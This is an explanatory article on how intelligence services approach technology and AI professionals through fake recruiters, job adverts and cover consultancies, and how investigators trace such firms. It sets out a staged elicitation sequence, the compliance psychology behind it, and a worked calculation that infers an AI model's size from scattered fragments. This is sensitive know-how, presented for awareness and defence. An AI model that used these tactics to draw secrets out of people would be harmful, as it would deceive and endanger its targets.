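# Covert intelligence approaches to technology professionals through fake recruiters and social media

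## What makes an online approach covert

In a covert online approach, someone working for an intelligence service hides that fact and poses as a recruiter, consultant or researcher to reach a person with useful knowledge. Many of these approaches begin on professional networking sites, especially LinkedIn. The person behind the profile may want a source who will supply information for years, or may only want the target to open a file that infects a computer.

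On 3 June 2026 the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, issued a joint warning about the practice. The warning, which appears in the Government of Canada's *Safeguarding our secrets*, describes Chinese military intelligence officers who advertise online for foreign policy and defence analysts. It lists those at risk as people with security clearances, military personnel, and others on the edge of government, such as academics, journalists and think tank staff. The list does not include software engineers or AI researchers. Canada's own guidance also covers sensitive posts in private companies and universities, as well as technology of strategic interest. Much of the public evidence likewise concerns officials and soldiers. Some concerns engineers in defence and cryptocurrency, and only a small part concerns people who build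 AI.

### The vocabulary of human intelligence

Human intelligence, or HUMINT, is information that people gather from other people. Engelsberg Ideas' *The Spy and the State* contrasts it with collection by technological means but notes that spies may use technology too. For example, an intelligence officer posing as a recruiter on LinkedIn uses a digital tool to gain a person's trust.

The source is the person who supplies the information. British officials call this person an "agent". *How Spies Operate*, published by MI5, Britain's domestic security service, explains that this confuses Americans, who use "agent" for an employee of the FBI or CIA and "informant" for the source. The handler is the intelligence officer, or someone working for one, who directs and pays the source. MI5's *Covert Human Intelligence Sources* also uses the title "case officer". Officers abroad often hold a diplomatic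 post as cover. Others use non-official cover, posing as business people, students or journalists. The fake recruiter is a minimal form of non-official cover, consisting of a photograph and a job title, whereas an officer in the past would have needed to build a life in a foreign city.

Intelligence services also work through intermediaries, outsiders who find or contact targets for them. Canada's guidance describes "collaborating proxies" who do the early research on targets. Some intermediaries know they work for an intelligence service, while others believe they work for an ordinary consultancy. Sources can also be unwitting, meaning they supply information without knowing that an intelligence service receives it.

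Cultivation is the handler's work of building a relationship in stages until the target supplies what the service wants. *Covert Connections*, an article by Lisenbee, a US Air Force cyberspace officer, divides the traditional cycle into five steps: find people with access, judge how open they are to recruitment, make the pitch, manage the source, and end the relationship if necessary. Elicitation is drawing out information through seemingly ordinary conversation, without openly asking for secrets. The SECURE Center's *What are elicitation attempts?* (2025), a short guide for American researchers, lists subtle questioning, professional requests, flattery and appeals to a person's expertise, and includes trade secrets and unpublished research in what is at stake. Elicitation is hard to notice because colleagues often ask each other about their work.

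### Three conditions

An online approach is covert when three things are true of it together:

1. The principal, meaning the party for whom the sender really acts, is an intelligence service, and someone hides this from the target.
2. The stated purpose is false or misleading.
3. The sender picked the target for access to information, to a computer system, or to other people who have either.

The Five Eyes bulletin describes recruiters who pose as staff of consultancies, think tanks or human resources firms and say they are outside China. They advertise analyst jobs for unnamed clients and rank the CVs they receive by how likely each applicant is to have access to sensitive information.

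British law contains a similar idea. Under *Part II Surveillance and covert human intelligence sources* of the Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act 2000, the purpose of a relationship is covert if someone conducts the relationship in a manner "calculated to ensure that one of the parties to the relationship is unaware" of that purpose. In a case about undercover police, the High Court judge Tugendhat (2013) explained that the source is covert because the other person does not know why the source wants the information or passes it on. The Act governs what British authorities may do with their own sources, so it applies only by analogy to a foreign officer's LinkedIn profile. The word "calculated" is still useful because it focuses on how the relationship was designed, so an approach stays covert even if the target sees through it immediately. The Act has no equivalent of the access condition,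 which is meant to separate intelligence work from other online deception.

An approach still counts as covert if the source later sees through the concealment. Canada's guidance notes that recruiters may never disclose their real affiliation, because this lets the source keep claiming ignorance. Some sources presumably guess and continue anyway, so they are no longer unwitting even though nobody has told them.

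### Hard cases

**A real headhunter for a foreign firm** often withholds the client's name in a first message and chooses candidates for exactly what they know. This is still recruitment, because the client is a company, the vacancy exists, and the headhunter wants to fill it. The old employer may lose some of its unpublished methods, but that is a dispute about trade secrets and competition. The approach is covert if the client is a cover company, a firm that exists to give an intelligence approach a commercial explanation. The headhunter is then an unwitting intermediary who believes every word of the message, while someone further up the chain arranged the deception. The three conditions therefore have to apply to the whole chain, even when the person who typed the message was sincere.

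**An expert network that pays for calls.** Expert networks connect paying clients with specialists, usually for an hour-long phone call. Lisenbee quotes a LinkedIn message offering a call of about an hour with a client researching security solutions, at a typical rate of $200 to $300 an hour. He treats the message as suspicious and says many colleagues had received similar ones. The article does not establish who sent it, and a legitimate expert network could have sent the same message, since paying specialists to help anonymous clients is normal in the industry. The call becomes a covert approach if the client is an intelligence service using a research project as cover. This is the hardest of the five cases to judge because only the client's identity may separate an innocent offer from a hostile one.

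Some fake recruiters are fraudsters after money. In *That "Confidential VP Role" in Your LinkedIn Inbox*, the blogger Trent (2026) describes a supposed recruiter for LG CNS, a real South Korean technology firm, who offered a vice-presidency in AI security in Cupertino and asked for an email address to send the job description to. Trent asked for the details in the message thread, got them, and then asked for a link to the posting on the company's own site. Trent thought the man was a scammer. If so, his identity and purpose were both false, but he was not working for an intelligence service, and he was after money or personal data. On the first day, though, a fraud and a covert approach may look much the same to the recipient. A financial motive also does not rule out a state, because North Korean hacking groups steal cryptocurrency. When such a group poses as a recruiter to reach an engineer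 with access to a company's funds, it meets all three conditions for a covert approach.

The word "approach" implies an exchange between people in which the target's trust in the persona (the invented or stolen identity) plays a part. The British Act also requires "a personal or other relationship". Phishing means tricking someone into opening a harmful link or giving up a password. If an intelligence service sends one named engineer a phishing email under a false name and pretext, the email seems to meet each condition, but nobody is cultivating the engineer. MI5 observes that cyber espionage removes the need for a human agent, because an officer can collect the information remotely. A single email with a malicious attachment therefore falls outside the definition. A recruiter who chats for two weeks and then sends a coding test containing malware falls within it, even if the damage to the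 computer is the same. Exchanges of two or three messages are a grey area, and it is probably not worth arguing over how to classify them.

A state-backed worker can also approach a company by applying for a job there. *Foreign Collection Methods*, a guide for people with reporting duties under US defence rules, lists "Seeking Employment" among the most common ways in which foreign organisations collect information. It doesn't show how common job-seeking is on its own, because it groups job-seeking with solicitation and marketing, and gives only a combined figure, over 80% of targeting cases, for that category and six others. An applicant who hides a state backer and wants the job for the access it gives meets all three conditions, with the employer as the target. An applicant who only wants the wage, and sends it home to a government under sanctions, does not meet the access condition, at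 least until someone at home asks for more than money. In both cases the defence lies mainly with whoever checks applicants, because an engineer's caution about incoming messages does little to stop a false applicant.

### Why professional networks suit the work

Finding a source used to take years of work by experienced officers or by trusted people already inside the target's institutions. *Geostrategically motivated co-option of social media* (Aaltola, 2019), a briefing paper for the Finnish Institute of International Affairs, explains how LinkedIn changed this. It draws on public cases from Germany, France and the United States, and on confidential cases from Finland, where at least several foreign policy experts were approached on LinkedIn.

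Members of the site make themselves easier to spot by publishing their employers, posts and skills. From these details, a careful reader can pick out someone who once held a sensitive job and whose career has since stalled, or who may be short of money. Search tools also make it possible to contact everyone in a chosen field at once, which Aaltola compares to fishing with a wide net. The paper's membership figures, 500 million people including 40 million "decision-makers", are several years old, and the site has grown since.

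Messages from strangers are also normal there, because people join to hear about opportunities. Aaltola points out that the stranger usually asks first for a short paid report, which is legal in many Western countries as long as it contains nothing confidential. Once the target accepts the connection, the false profile gains a little credibility from the target's own network. Lisenbee describes a US Air Force security specialist who corresponded for five years with Dickson Yeo, a Singaporean working for Chinese intelligence, and endorsed Yeo on LinkedIn in at least eight categories.

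The work is also cheap. Lisenbee puts LinkedIn's basic recruiter subscription at $180 a month, which includes advanced search and automatic suggestions of similar people. Yeo said after his arrest that the site's algorithm had helped him greatly, because it suggested more people after each search and each new contact. Officers in traditional human intelligence have needed about seven years to become proficient. Working online removes the need for some of that training, though perhaps less than Lisenbee implies, because someone still has to judge people and keep them talking.

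Distance also protects the officer. An officer working online from Beijing cannot be caught meeting a source in Washington, and Lisenbee argues that this removes the political consequences of an arrest on foreign soil. Aaltola does not discuss arrest but says that false accounts are hard to trace to their owners, so a government can deny involvement. The protection is only partial, because an intermediary who travels, or who lives in the target's country, can still be arrested. US authorities arrested Yeo, and he went to prison.

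Aaltola also sees risks for the service. The other side's security services are likely to notice a campaign of thousands of messages, and a promising reply may come from someone already working for them, so the recruiters have to screen the people who reply. Aaltola concedes that it is difficult to evaluate how effective mass recruitment is, but infers from its continued use that it succeeds. That inference is weak, because a service can keep using a method this cheap for years even if nearly every message fails.

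This analysis is not specific to engineers. The same mechanism should also work on AI staff, who post detailed career histories and hear from real recruiters so often that one more message attracts no attention. This is an inference from how the platform works, so it is not evidence of how often anyone has tried.

### Who makes the approaches

ClearanceJobs' *The Dark Side of LinkedIn* (2023) reports that Yeo worked through LinkedIn for the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence service. The Five Eyes bulletin of June 2026 covers China's military intelligence services. Beijing has repeatedly rejected such claims as fabrication and slander, according to Arab News' *Five Eyes security alliance warns of Chinese espionage threat* (2026). North Korean hacking groups use invented jobs mainly to deliver malware. Lisenbee says Iranian services have also tried to use LinkedIn,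 mentions Russia and North Korea in the same line, and ranks China as the greatest threat on the platform. That ranking is about risks to American defence personnel and may not hold for other targets, such as cryptocurrency developers.

Western services also recruit online, sometimes openly. CBS News' *CIA releases new video aiming to recruit Chinese military officers* reports that early in 2026 the CIA released a Mandarin-language video urging Chinese military officers to make contact and explaining how to do so securely. Because the CIA put its name to the appeal, the principal is not hidden and the video is not a covert approach, even if the contact after an officer replies is secret. The video does not show whether the agency also uses false recruiters.

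Technology companies on both sides are part of this contest. The CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, said on 8 September 2026 that competition with China required different intelligence targets, the trade publication MeriTalk reported. *CIA seeks to use all aspects of spying against China* (2026), a commentary in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, attributed to Ellis the view that information held by Chinese companies in AI, semiconductors and biotechnology can count as intelligence for the agency.

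## How a job offer becomes a request for secrets

The Five Eyes agencies' June 2026 bulletin divides a typical recruitment into five steps, from a job advert to payment for information that is not public. The version published by the Government of Canada lists as targets clearance holders, military personnel and people on the edge of government. It specifically mentions specialists in defence, foreign affairs, and security and intelligence, and personnel stationed in the Indo-Pacific who know about capabilities and general activities there. People on the edge of government include freelance writers and anyone with links to the defence, security, policy or economic sectors. An engineer at a commercial AI company fits the list, if at all, only as someone with links to one of those sectors.

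The agencies say that they have identified people who took part, and that some of them lost their jobs or security clearances or faced prosecution. They do not name anyone or estimate how many applicants reach each step.

### The five steps

The recruiter advertises for an analyst on LinkedIn, a job board such as Indeed, or the freelancing site Upwork. Applicants believe they are writing to an ordinary consultancy, and because they contacted it first, they have little reason to wonder why they were chosen. Each CV gives the intelligence service a work history, contact details and perhaps a mention of a clearance. The recruiters then rank the CVs by likely access to sensitive information. The Government of Canada tells applicants to watch for a generic job description, an "expert" post that asks for little experience, and a company with a short history, broken website links and no physical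 address. It also lists spelling mistakes, though these are probably a weaker clue now that language models can write clean English. A real two-person consultancy might also show several of these signs.

Some applicants then have an interview, always online. The recruiter asks about their contacts in government, and may ask serving military members about their role, their unit's activities, and their home base or ship. This seems like normal screening to the applicant, but it shows the intelligence service whether the access suggested by the CV is real and how freely the person talks. One warning sign is a question with no bearing on the advertised work, since someone hired to write about trade policy from open sources doesn't need to name friends in a ministry. Another is speed, as the US National Counterintelligence and Security Center warns in *Online Targeting of Current & Former U.S.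 Government Employees* (2025) that hiring and payment may take only a few weeks instead of several months.

The recruiter then asks for a trial report on China's relations with another country, Indo-Pacific defence issues, or international trade. The candidate can write it from newspapers and takes it for a test of competence. It partly is, but the intelligence service also learns whether the candidate delivers and whether the report contains anything the newspapers didn't print. Little looks wrong at this point because the report itself may be entirely proper, though it is odd for an unnamed client to pay well for a summary of public material. The *Joint Five Eyes Bulletin* from New Zealand's security service (NZSIS) describes the same slow start, and adds that by the time candidates realise something is wrong, they have often shared information they would otherwise have withheld.

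The recruiter now says the client needs more privileged information for further reports. The target believes a demanding customer wants better value. For the intelligence service, this request is the decisive test, because the reply shows whether the target will hand over non-public information when asked. The request is also the clearest warning sign in the sequence, especially when the recruiter offers higher pay for such information.

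At some point the recruiter also moves the conversation to a supposedly more secure platform, such as an encrypted messaging app. The bulletin places this move alongside the request for privileged material, but Canada's own guidance says recruiters make it as early as they can. An analysis of LinkedIn scams, which Onrec quotes in advice to jobseekers, found that harmful contacts were twice as likely to ask for such a move. But that analysis covered fraud, not espionage, and honest recruiters often switch to email or the phone, so the move means little without another warning sign.

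The agencies list payment last, but it probably starts earlier, since recruits are paid for each report. They receive from a few hundred to several thousand dollars per report and may hear that more sensitive material will earn more. The money arrives through PayPal, Payoneer, Zelle, Skrill, Wise, Western Union, electronic transfer or cryptocurrency. The recruit sees a freelance fee, while the intelligence service learns what price is enough and gains a record that the person took the money. Many freelancers use these channels, so the name on the paying account is a better warning sign than the payment method. The account often belongs to an individual the recruit has never met.

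### David and Penny

In City Security Magazine's *Think before you link*, a senior official at CPNI, the predecessor of Britain's National Protective Security Authority (NPSA), describes an older British case with the identities disguised. "Penny", from an international consulting firm, asked to connect with "David", a civil servant, on a professional networking site. He accepted, partly because they had contacts in common. After a month of messages she suggested they move to email, and there they discussed international events and she drew out details of his expertise. She then invited him on an all-expenses-paid trip abroad. At their first meeting David received a gift and agreed to write reports on geopolitical events for a large fee. The security services then stepped in. David lost his job and his clearance, although the account doesn't mention him giving away any secrets.

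Penny had to choose David first and then spend weeks winning him over. With an advert, candidates come forward and the service only has to sort them. According to The Record's *Five Eyes warn Chinese spies are using job sites to recruit insiders*, recruiters are shifting from direct contact towards adverts, which number in the thousands. Andrew Hampton, the head of the NZSIS, tells people to be wary of unsolicited offers. That familiar advice might have saved David, but it is less useful to people who answer adverts, because they have solicited the contact. MI5 (2026) therefore refers job seekers to separate guidance called *Applicant Beware*.

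The two routes are much the same from the first paid report onwards. The target agrees to harmless work, accepts money for it, and gets on well with the recruiter before being asked for anything sensitive.

### Why small steps work

In *An Alternative Framework for Agent Recruitment*, a March 2013 article in the CIA's journal, Burkett argues that the agency's officers think too much in terms of money, ideology, blackmail and ego when they recruit spies. He prefers six principles of influence from the psychologist Robert Cialdini: reciprocation, authority, scarcity, commitment and consistency, liking, and social proof, which means taking a cue from what others do. The fake job offer uses several of these. Penny's gift and free trip create an obligation to give something back, and a "limited" vacancy uses scarcity.

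Commitment matters most when the requests grow gradually. In Burkett's example, the officer first asks for a piece of non-public information, classically an internal telephone directory. The directory may be worth little, but once the person has handed it over, the officer can present each later request as more of the same. Burkett adds that this need not involve blackmail, because people like to act consistently with what they have already done. His article draws on CIA training and Cialdini's general research, so it is better evidence of how intelligence professionals think than of how often the technique succeeds.

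Psychologists have tested the underlying idea on harmless requests. In two experiments, Freedman and Fraser (*Compliance without Pressure*, 1966) found that people who had agreed to a small request were more likely to agree to a larger one, even when a different person made the larger request. This is called the "foot-in-the-door" effect. Burger (*The Foot-In-The-Door Compliance Procedure*, 1999) reviewed later research and concluded that several processes contribute to it, including commitment, consistency and how people come to see themselves after saying yes.

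A related tactic, the "low-ball", is to get someone to agree to a request and then make it more demanding. Burger and Caputo (2015), in *The low-ball compliance procedure*, combined 19 studies and found that 53.7% of people complied when the request became more demanding after they had agreed, compared with 32.6% of those who heard the full request at the start. The size of the increase mattered a lot. In one of the studies, researchers asked for donations to a cancer charity. When they asked for $2 outright, 26.3% of people gave it. When they asked for $1.50 and then for another 50 cents, 40.5% gave the full $2. Only 18.9% did so when the first request was for $1, and 10.8% when it was for 50 cents. Burger and Caputo suggest that a big jump makes people feel tricked or exceeds what they consider reasonable. If the same holds for information, a recruiter who asks for a newspaper summary and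 then jumps to a confidential document should do worse than one who makes no such jump.

Burger and Caputo also report that the low-ball effect shrank or disappeared when a different person made the more demanding request, perhaps because people felt bound to whoever they had first agreed to help. The recruiter in the bulletin avoids this problem by remaining the target's friendly contact throughout and blaming each new demand on a client whom the target never meets.

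Burkett cites a study of Americans caught spying in which 47% of those active in the first 32 years after 1947 gave money as their motive, as did 74% of those exposed in the 1980s. But paying someone for a small first favour can make them less willing to do another. *The Effects of Monetary Incentives and Labeling on the Foot-in-the-Door Effect* (Burger and Caldwell, 2003) reports that people given a dollar to sign a petition on homelessness were less willing to help with a food drive two days later than people who had signed for nothing. They were also less likely to see themselves as altruistic. A paid report doesn't depend on altruism, however, and the fee may help the target feel like a consultant, for whom answering a client's follow-up questions is part of the job. This is a guess, since the experiment didn't test paid professional work.

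*The A to Z of Information Elicitation*, a summary by the British security research centre CREST, reports that even blatantly insincere flattery makes people more cooperative. CREST also warns that most elicitation research uses undergraduates, and that common techniques seem to work less well on people of other ages and cultures. The NCSC lists heavy praise as a warning sign, especially when the recruiter knows that the candidate has worked for the government. According to City Security Magazine, CPNI's behavioural research found strong parallels between these approaches and online romance and financial scams, where the fraudster also studies the victim's circumstances before choosing what to say.

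Admitting a mistake is also difficult. Burger and Caputo think some people accept the higher price because backing out would make them look insincere. For someone who has already sent a client one internal detail, backing out may also mean confessing to an employer, and each further report adds to what they must confess. David's dismissal suggests that the fear of confessing is reasonable. Burkett describes an extreme case. In 1985, the CIA officer Aldrich Ames offered information to the Soviet embassy for $50,000, intending to make only one sale. Without threatening him, his KGB contact said that Ames's safety was the only concern and asked which Soviet officials might be able to expose him. Ames wrote out a list of almost all the CIA's sources in the Soviet Union.

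None of the experiments involved secrets, a career or the risk of prison, so their percentages do not carry over to espionage. Even with the low-ball technique, nearly half of the subjects refused. An intelligence service that places thousands of adverts can still recruit people if a far larger share refuse.

### How harmless fragments add up

Many targets never see secrets, but the agencies say that unclassified information on policy, military capabilities or installations can be combined with more sensitive reporting to form a "comprehensive operational picture". NPSA, as quoted by The Record, describes a person's insights and contacts as "pieces of the jigsaw". CPNI's *Espionage it still happens and it still matters* applies the same image to junior staff, who may hold mundane information that is valuable to a foreign service even though their employer rates their jobs as low-risk.

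Fragments can also do something that jigsaw pieces cannot, because a few of them together may let an analyst calculate a fact that nobody disclosed. Take an AI company that keeps the size of its newest model secret. All the numbers here are invented. One contact mentions that the company trained the model on 20,000 chips. A building contractor remembers that the job kept the site busy for 90 days, which is about 7.8 million seconds. The chip's maker advertises a top speed of 10¹⁵ operations per second, and published papers suggest that large training jobs reach about 40% of top speed. Multiplying these gives the total computation:

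20,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.8 million ≈ 6 × 10²⁵ operations

A common rule of thumb is that training the simplest large language models takes about six operations per parameter per token. A parameter is one of the numbers the model learns, and a token is a word or piece of a word in the training text. If training took 6 × 10²⁵ operations and someone else lets slip that the company used 20 trillion tokens, dividing the operations by six and then by 20 trillion gives a model of roughly 500 billion parameters.

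The estimate is rough, and it falls by a quarter if the true speed was 30% of the maximum instead of 40%. A second contact who confirms one of the figures narrows the range, so an intelligence service may pay for information it already partly has. The result gives no access to the model weights and does not explain how to train the model well. Still, no contributor revealed the secret, and none could have known from their own piece that anyone was working it out.

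Taken to its limit, this reasoning would mean staff could say nothing about their work, a rule nobody could follow. The NCSC asks employers to tell staff exactly which information is sensitive. That is hard when facts are sensitive only in combination, but an employer can at least name the few quantities that make the calculation possible.

### A constructed example: the infrastructure engineer

The bulletin's adverts are for policy and defence analysts, but NPSA's *Think before you link*, a British government briefing pack for senior managers, also counts people in private companies and universities with access to commercially sensitive technology or research among the likely targets. Its mock profile is of a data engineer at a defence firm. The case below applies the bulletin's sequence to an AI company. The case is fictional, including the engineer, the consultancy and the fees.

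An engineer who keeps an AI company's training cluster running answers an advert for a freelance "AI infrastructure analyst". After a short video call, the consultancy offers her $600 for a market overview covering who sells the chips, who builds the data centres, and where supply is tight. She writes it in a weekend from company announcements and the trade press, and discloses nothing confidential. If her contract requires her to declare outside work and she has not done so, she has already breached it, though that is a matter between her and her employer. The consultancy now knows that she will complete the work it pays for, and it can see which paragraphs she wrote with more confidence than her sources justify.

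Her contact is delighted with the report. The client will now pay $1,500 for a few pages on typical cluster sizes for training large models, and the contact suggests using a messaging app because the client is "sensitive about competitors". The question sounds fair because public estimates exist, and she may report the published range. But if she adds that most companies are really near the top of that range, and she knows this only because her own employer is, she has disclosed something confidential without naming anyone. Telling the client that a published estimate is too low would have the same effect. She can test each sentence by asking whether a well-read outsider with no job in the industry could have written it.

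A week later, the contact says the client found the section on cluster sizes the most useful thing it has read all year, and would pay $4,000 to understand how a leading company makes its choices in practice. The contact asks how her team divides a model across thousands of chips, how often it saves training progress in case hardware fails, and which approaches it tried and gave up. These are algorithmic secrets, the unpublished methods for building or training AI models that staff largely carry in their heads. She could answer from memory without copying a file, so software that watches for large downloads would not detect the disclosure. Any honest answer would breach her duty to her employer, whoever the client is. Whether it would also be a crime depends on the law that applies and on what she knew or suspected about the client.

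She would probably have refused this request if it had come first. But it is the third, it comes from someone she likes who has paid her twice, and it is for a little more detail on a subject she has already covered. If she had reported the contact after the market overview, she would have faced some embarrassment at most. Now she would also have to explain the pages on cluster sizes.

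## Fake consultancies and how investigators trace them

A person approached by a consultancy can look it up before writing a report for it. A cover company has to look like a business to strangers, so whoever runs it must publish a name, a website, an address and some staff, and advertise where suitable people will see it. Each of these leaves records, many of them held by others. With patience, an outsider can often use them to show that a firm is not the business it appears to be, and sometimes that one party runs several such firms. It is much harder to show that an intelligence service is behind them, and most of the public evidence does not establish this.

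### What a cover company needs

Candidates will look at a fake consultancy's website first, and operators tend to copy an existing site instead of building their own. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington research institute for foreign policy and national security, has traced several groups of suspicious sites. Its May 2025 memo on a group it calls the Smiao network describes Wavemax Innov, supposedly a public policy institute in Singapore (FDD, 2025). Between 51% and 75% of the code on each of Wavemax Innov's pages also appeared on the site of a New Jersey roofing company, and its home page still mentioned roof repairs. Legitimate small firms use templates too, but they don't usually leave in text about another company's business.

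A fake consultancy also needs to be legally registered, or appear to be, so investigators check company records. FDD searched a commercial database of Asian company records and found no Wavemax in Singapore. Finding a firm on a register proves much less. For example, RiverMerge Strategies, another firm in the Smiao network, shared its name and address with a company registered in Colorado. CNA's *Singapore-registered firm used fake employees and recruitment methods mirroring foreign intelligence playbook* (2026) reports that Infoassa advertised at least six events at its premises over four months. CNA checked the latest, scheduled for 7 August, and found that it never took place.

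Investigators can easily check a consultancy's addresses, telephone numbers and charity numbers because other organizations issue them. One site described in FDD's *Suspicious Firms Still Seek Professionals With Military and Government Experience* (2026) listed a British charity number that belonged to an unrelated London charity. Its London and Washington telephone numbers came from ranges that regulators reserve for film, television and advertising.

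The firm also needs employees with names and faces. In a September 2025 memo on a separate group, the Foresight network, FDD (2025) found a chief executive named "John Doe" at Foresight and Strategy and a partner named "James Doe" at another firm. The second firm's portraits came from the demonstration pages of a website template, and their file names still began with "law-firm". Foresight and Strategy was advertising for analysts in 2025, more than three years after its domain was registered, which makes it less likely that the placeholder name was there only because nobody had finished the site.

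Job adverts have to be public to reach candidates, so anyone can compare them. Two firms in the Foresight network used identical job descriptions, although neither acknowledged the other. Contracts and confidentiality agreements make the work look ordinary and probably discourage recruits from discussing it with colleagues. But a contract has to name the other party, so a candidate can ask for that party's registration details and call its office on a number obtained from another source.

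The payment route is the hardest part to fake because real money has to reach the recruit. An operator can open an account under a false name, but the payment company still keeps a record of where the funds came from. Police can obtain these records with a court order, but researchers at an institute like FDD normally cannot, so they work mainly from websites, adverts and internet records. These sources are more useful for showing that a firm is fake than for identifying who funds it.

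### The seizure of 13 domains

On 10 June 2026, US authorities seized 13 website domains and replaced the sites with an FBI notice. According to an FBI affidavit cited by the Justice Department, the operators had begun creating the sites in November 2023. The supposed organisations included Centrik Global Consulting, Rightinfo Consulting and GeoIndopacific, and a few were presented as peace foundations.

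The sites and their job postings offered "consulting" work for unspecified clients and invited current and former government and military employees to apply. The operators recruited on platforms including Upwork, Expertia AI, Hubstaff Talent, Wellfound and Post Job Free. Lybrand's CNN report, *FBI seizes over a dozen websites*, lists openings such as "Defense Analyst" and "Jobs for Ex-Military Personnel". Neither account lists an engineering job title.

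The operators used aliases, the stolen identities of real people, and AI-generated photographs. They moved conversations to Telegram and other encrypted apps, paid relatively large sums for research reports, and pressed candidates for "exclusive" or "insider" information. FDD's *FBI Web Domain Seizures Highlight China's Virtual Espionage Strategy* (2026) reports that the supposed staff of one firm had the same names as characters in the 2004 comedy *Anchorman*. The operators paid through PayPal from foreign bank cards and overseas accounts. According to the Justice Department, they held online payment accounts under invented names and used cryptocurrency to hide their identities and the source of the payments.

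The affidavit alleges that the operators conspired to bribe serving and former officials, steal identities and launder money across borders, but not that they conspired to commit espionage. None of the alleged offences appears to depend on which government, if any, wanted the reports, so investigators could make the case for seizure without first proving that. A judge found probable cause on 5 June, according to News Made Clear's *CNN reports possible new website link in FBI inquiry* (2026), but that is not a finding of guilt. The affidavit also describes a recruit who sent a report to a contact at Rightinfo in 2024, though it is not established whether the report contained anything classified.

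The Justice Department's headline refers to "suspected Chinese agents", but the FBI officials quoted in the announcement attribute the sites to Chinese intelligence services without the word "suspected". The operators have denied that any foreign government was involved. Their denial is weak evidence because an intelligence officer would say the same, although a fraudster using stolen identities could say it truthfully. The FBI may have stronger evidence than the announcement contains. The announcement mostly describes deception, and the main evidence of a link to Beijing in its account of the scheme is that the postings concerned topics of interest to the Chinese government.

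The Justice Department did not say which Chinese service it suspected. The Five Eyes had attributed the same method to military intelligence in their bulletin the week before, but the two announcements may not describe the same operation.

### The Smiao network and common control

FDD's May 2025 memo describes its technical evidence in much more detail. The investigation began when FDD found RiverMerge Strategies while searching LinkedIn for geopolitical risk jobs. From there it found Dustrategy, which posed as a headhunting firm; Tsubasa Insight, supposedly a Japanese policy consultancy; and Wavemax Innov. FDD traced all four firms to Smiao Intelligence, a Chinese internet services company that it believes is real.

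The main clue was a shared server. A server is a computer that stores websites and sends them to visitors, and the domain name system (DNS) matches each domain name to a server's numerical address, called an IP address. DNS shows only the current address, but security companies collect past records in archives known as **passive DNS**. An investigator can use these to see where a site used to be hosted, even after its owner has moved it or taken it down. The investigator finds a suspicious site's old address, then searches for other domains that have used it.

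For RiverMerge, that search returned all five firms. Their sites were on one server between 7 December 2024 and 14 March 2025, and FDD found nothing else on it. Hosting companies often put hundreds of unrelated customers on one machine, so a shared address usually means very little. But a server with only five sites probably has a single administrator, so this is good evidence of common control, at least of the machine.

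FDD also found that four of the sites shared an **SSL certificate**, which lets a browser check which site it has reached and encrypt the connection. When FDD opened the encrypted versions of the Wavemax, Tsubasa and Smiao sites, the browser warned that the certificate belonged to Dustrategy. The pages also showed Dustrategy's content, unlike the unencrypted versions. This commonly happens when an administrator has set up encryption for only one site on a server, because encrypted requests for the other sites then go to that one by default. The shared certificate and misplaced pages are therefore largely consequences of the shared server, and counting them as separate evidence that the sites were linked would overstate the case.

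A database error ties the sites to Smiao by name. Many websites keep their text in a database and fetch it whenever someone opens a page. Dustrategy's site once displayed an error message showing that it had tried to read a table named "tp_smiao" in a database named "dustrategy_com". Someone unconnected to Smiao would have little reason to choose that table name. However, FDD dates the message to 19 March 2024 and the registration of Dustrategy's domain to 25 March. A site can't normally display an error before its domain exists, so one date is probably wrong, unless an earlier owner had let the domain lapse. The table name is still informative, but the conflicting dates are a reason to check the original capture.

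RiverMerge had also used the same telephone number as a website that company records connect to Smiao's parent firm. This link is useful because it does not depend on the server.

**Cloned pages** are weaker evidence of a common owner and can mislead investigators. About 90% of the code on Dustrategy's home page also appears on the home page of Kforce, apparently a legitimate American staffing company. Dustrategy's site also carried a Google Analytics tracking number previously associated with Kforce. The number was presumably copied along with the code, so an investigator who treated it as a sign of common ownership, as investigators often do, would have wrongly added Kforce to the network. Three of the Smiao sites partly copied legitimate businesses. FDD takes this as a sign of a single creator, but copying is such an obvious shortcut that it is only slight evidence of one.

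There is strong evidence that the same people built or ran the sites. FDD concludes that one or more people at Smiao probably created the other four firms for intelligence purposes. But Smiao's business included building websites for customers, so a customer could have ordered the four false consultancies without the staff asking what they were for, and the server records would look the same in either case.

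### Chinese origin

The email provider is the best technical clue to where the sites came from. A domain's public MX records list the servers that receive its mail, and its SPF records list the servers allowed to send mail in its name. These records showed that four of the five firms had used Chengmail, a small Chinese provider that gets a fraction of the webmail traffic of the technology company Tencent. A consultancy in Tokyo or Colorado would be unlikely to use it. RiverMerge and Tsubasa later switched to another provider, perhaps to hide the connection.

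Tencent also owns the server that hosted the five sites, but this is weaker evidence because foreign customers can rent from Chinese cloud companies. Other details are stronger evidence. The registration record for RiverMerge's domain gave Beijing as the location. Dustrategy's code contained notes between developers in simplified Chinese, and its "submit your resume" button led to an error page in Chinese.

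It seems unlikely that someone planted these clues to throw suspicion on China, because the changes FDD observed removed information. RiverMerge had dropped its Colorado address from its website by 26 March 2025, and Smiao's site went offline that month, while Reuters was reviewing the findings. The timing of Smiao's disappearance suggests that somebody noticed the attention, though a legitimate company facing an embarrassing story might also have taken its site down.

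Similar evidence links the three main firms in the Foresight network, which shared a dedicated email server and whose domains were all registered in China within about two months, from December 2021 to February 2022. FDD left open whether a fourth site, Global Affairs Review, was connected to the network, because it ran on different technology and shared no servers with the others. The site did list the same apparently invented executives as one of the three firms. Its code also contained a Beijing web developer's name, but that identifies at most the person who built the page.

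### The step to an intelligence service

Servers, certificates and mail settings show how someone set up a website, but not who wanted the information. An intelligence service that hires an ordinary web company leaves the same traces as any other customer, so the case for state direction rests on what the firms seemed to be doing.

The fake consultancies were looking for people who had worked in government. On 6 February 2025, a post linked to Wavemax appeared on Craigslist's Washington jobs board, offering work to "Recently Laid-Off U.S. Government Employees". RiverMerge wanted people with government experience and recruiters with strong networks in Washington. The logos of its supposed clients were samples that designers had posted online, which suggests that it had no real clients. The network also had some interest in AI researchers, according to FDD analyst Max Lesser, cited in The Japan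 Times (2025). FDD notes that the network resembles earlier Chinese operations, including Dickson Yeo's fake consultancy.

These facts all fit an intelligence operation, but some also fit other explanations. A fraudster might advertise well-paid jobs to collect CVs and identity details from people who had just lost their salaries. A private research company in China might want former American officials to write for its customers, and might hide its location because many of those officials would refuse to work for a company there. IC Consulting, another site connected with Smiao, openly gave its location as Beijing. It sought former government officials and a part-time assistant to post adverts on American recruitment sites. It was either an intelligence front with very poor cover or a business that saw no need to hide where it was.

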